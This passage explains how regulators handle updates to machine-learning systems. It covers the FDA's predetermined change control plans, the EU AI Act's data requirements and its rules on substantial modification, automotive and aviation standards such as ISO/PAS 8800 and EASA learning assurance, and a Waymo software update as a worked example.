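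### Rules for changing a medical model

The US regulates road vehicles mainly after they go on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can seek a recall when it finds a defect. Medical devices, by contrast, need authorisation before sale, which raises the question of whether a hospital supplier has to apply again every time it retrains a network.

Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. The test protocol should cover the data,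 the retraining method, the performance a new version must reach and how users will get the update.

Suppose a company sells a network that detects pneumonia and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could permit retraining on images from those scanners if the new version performs well enough on a separate test set. An update could meet a threshold for average accuracy despite many negative flips, even if most of them affect a single group of patients. A plan that also limits negative flips and sets a minimum accuracy for each group would guard against more of the failures that researchers have found. The company would also need to check whether doctors' use of the old version had influenced the new labels.

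### The EU AI Act on data and substantial modification

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Providers must also look for gaps in the data and take account of the places and settings where people will use the system.

These requirements address coverage gaps and distribution shift more directly than shortcuts. A network could learn to rely on chest drains even if its training X-rays represented a hospital's patients perfectly. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, so a provider cannot defend such a network by citing the quality of its data. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act also requires measures against feedback loops.

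A high-risk system needs a new compliance assessment under the Act after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Like the FDA's approach, this benefits manufacturers that decide early what they will change and how they will check the result.

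The definition depends partly on a change's effects, which engineers may not know. Waymo's August release changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions, and nothing in that description suggests that cars would start driving past school buses. Under a rule like the EU's, someone would have had to find that effect through testing before they could tell that the change was substantial.

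The Act as adopted set August 2026 as the date when its requirements would start to apply to most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the current text.

### Cars and aircraft

Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws, but lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they add AI rules to those laws. For cars, the EU already applies UN Regulation 156, which requires manufacturers to have a process for managing software updates and to assess whether an update affects any system that the authorities have approved.

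In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the preparation and checking of datasets, testing, and monitoring after release. It complements older standards for faults in vehicle electronics and for hazards that arise without any fault. A company that follows it must argue, with evidence, that its data cover the conditions in which the car will drive. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and following it does not prove that a particular release is safe.

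Aviation is the most cautious about learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed *learning assurance*, a process in which developers document and check each step from the choice of data to the trained network. They must show that the data are complete and representative for the operational design domain. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only networks that stop learning before approval. In November 2025 EASA made its first proposal for formal rules on trustworthy AI. If a manufacturer retrains an approved network, this counts as a change to the aircraft's design, and the manufacturer must show compliance again.

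Requiring approval before release might have stopped Waymo's August update if the reviewers had asked for tests with school buses that were loading passengers. It could also have delayed the repair. Waymo began installing its fix six days after deciding to. A two-month review would have left the faulty version on the road until January, unless the company had rolled it back or stopped driving near school buses.
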